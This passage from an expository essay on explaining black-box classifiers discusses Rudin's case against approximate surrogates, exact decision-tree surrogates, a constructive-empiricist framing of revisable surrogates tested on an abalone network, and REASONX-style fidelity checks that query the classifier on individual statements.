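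Rudin has a good reply. She defines one kind of black box as a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and an explanation is supposed to help people understand it, which an unreadable tree does not do. Her claim is convincing if we restate it to say that an exact surrogate should replace the original when people can read the surrogate. The credit forests that Vidal and colleagues converted had exact trees with about 39 leaves on average, and a bank with such a tree would need a special reason to keep the forest, such as wanting its scores as well as its decisions.

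But the restated dilemma leaves out exact trees that people consult without reading. The exact trees for breast cancer averaged 890 leaves. A program can search such a tree for a short sufficient reason for one patient's diagnosis, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The reason also holds for the forest because the tree matches it exactly, and the doctor reads only the reason. This is an alternative to both of Rudin's options, but it is limited because an exact tree may be impractical to build for larger forests and some classifiers have no short reasons.

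### Surrogates as revisable theories

Defenders of approximate surrogates can answer that scientific models are also incomplete, and that we judge them by how well they fit the observations. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, develop this idea using constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. In this view, accepting a theory means believing that it fits everything observable and committing to use it. Someone can accept a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe.

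By this standard, a classifier's surrogate must agree with every recorded observation, and somebody must revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. Its documentation must state what counts as an observation, which cases the surrogate does not cover, and how revisions work. The surrogate is not meant to describe how the classifier computes its answers.

One test of this used a neural network that predicts the age class of abalone, a type of shellfish, from seven measurements. The surrogate is a set of boxes, each giving ranges for up to three measurements and a class for any animal within those ranges. LIME chooses the measurements by estimating which ones most influenced the network's prediction for an individual animal. When a new animal does not fit, the program enlarges a box, adds one or breaks up a box with the wrong class. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate had 20 boxes,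 and 187 observations (4.5%) had required a revision.

A surrogate built from boxes and revised as new observations arrive is guaranteed to match the classifier only on the labels recorded so far. It has two advantages over an ordinary sample match. Each new observation tests the surrogate before changing it, so the record of revisions shows how often the surrogate has failed. The boxes also leave gaps, so the surrogate gives no answer for many unfamiliar inputs, whereas a tree assigns every input a class.

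Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can match all the observations and still work differently. They reduce this problem by recording LIME's estimates as well as the network's labels. In the two-tree example, reliable LIME estimates would show whether income or group mattered. But Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that LIME's explanations can vary significantly with small changes in sampling, so some of the recorded observations might change if repeated.

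The comparison with science is therefore a good defence of using surrogates, if people claim no more than the evidence supports. It does not help a bank that wants to tell an applicant why the classifier refused them, because that is a claim about the classifier, not just past labels.

### Testing one statement at a time

Another defence is to use the tree only where its fidelity is high. REASONX, by State and colleagues, lets users limit explanations to leaves where the surrogate's estimated fidelity is above a chosen level, such as 95%. Users can also add conditions to a counterfactual, such as keeping an applicant's age fixed.

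Adding conditions can change the fidelity. If a leaf's fidelity is 95% and the conditions leave only 5% of its inputs, the tree could disagree with the classifier on all of them, by the same calculation as for small groups. REASONX therefore re-estimates the fidelity of each counterfactual rule. It draws 10,000 random inputs that satisfy the rule, queries the classifier on them and reports how often the classifier gives the class the rule predicts. If the rule describes a single input, one query is enough.

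The method gives an estimate only if the rule fixes every categorical feature and bounds every numerical one. It draws inputs uniformly within those bounds, ignoring correlations between features, so the estimate may differ from the fidelity among real people.

The same approach works for other statements in the opening table. To test whether certain values are a sufficient reason, the bank can query the classifier on 300 random inputs with those values. If all 300 get the predicted class, exceptions are rare, by the same calculation as for fidelity. To test whether a feature is irrelevant, the bank can change it for 300 random applicants and see whether any decision changes. Changing race or gender would probably have exposed the bail model that most students trusted after seeing a surrogate without those features.

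In these tests, the tree only supplies statements to check, and the evidence comes from the classifier, so the tree's overall fidelity matters much less. One query to the classifier can confirm a counterfactual from a tree with 90% fidelity or refute one from a tree with 99% fidelity. But the tests require access to the classifier, which the bank has and a refused applicant usually does not.
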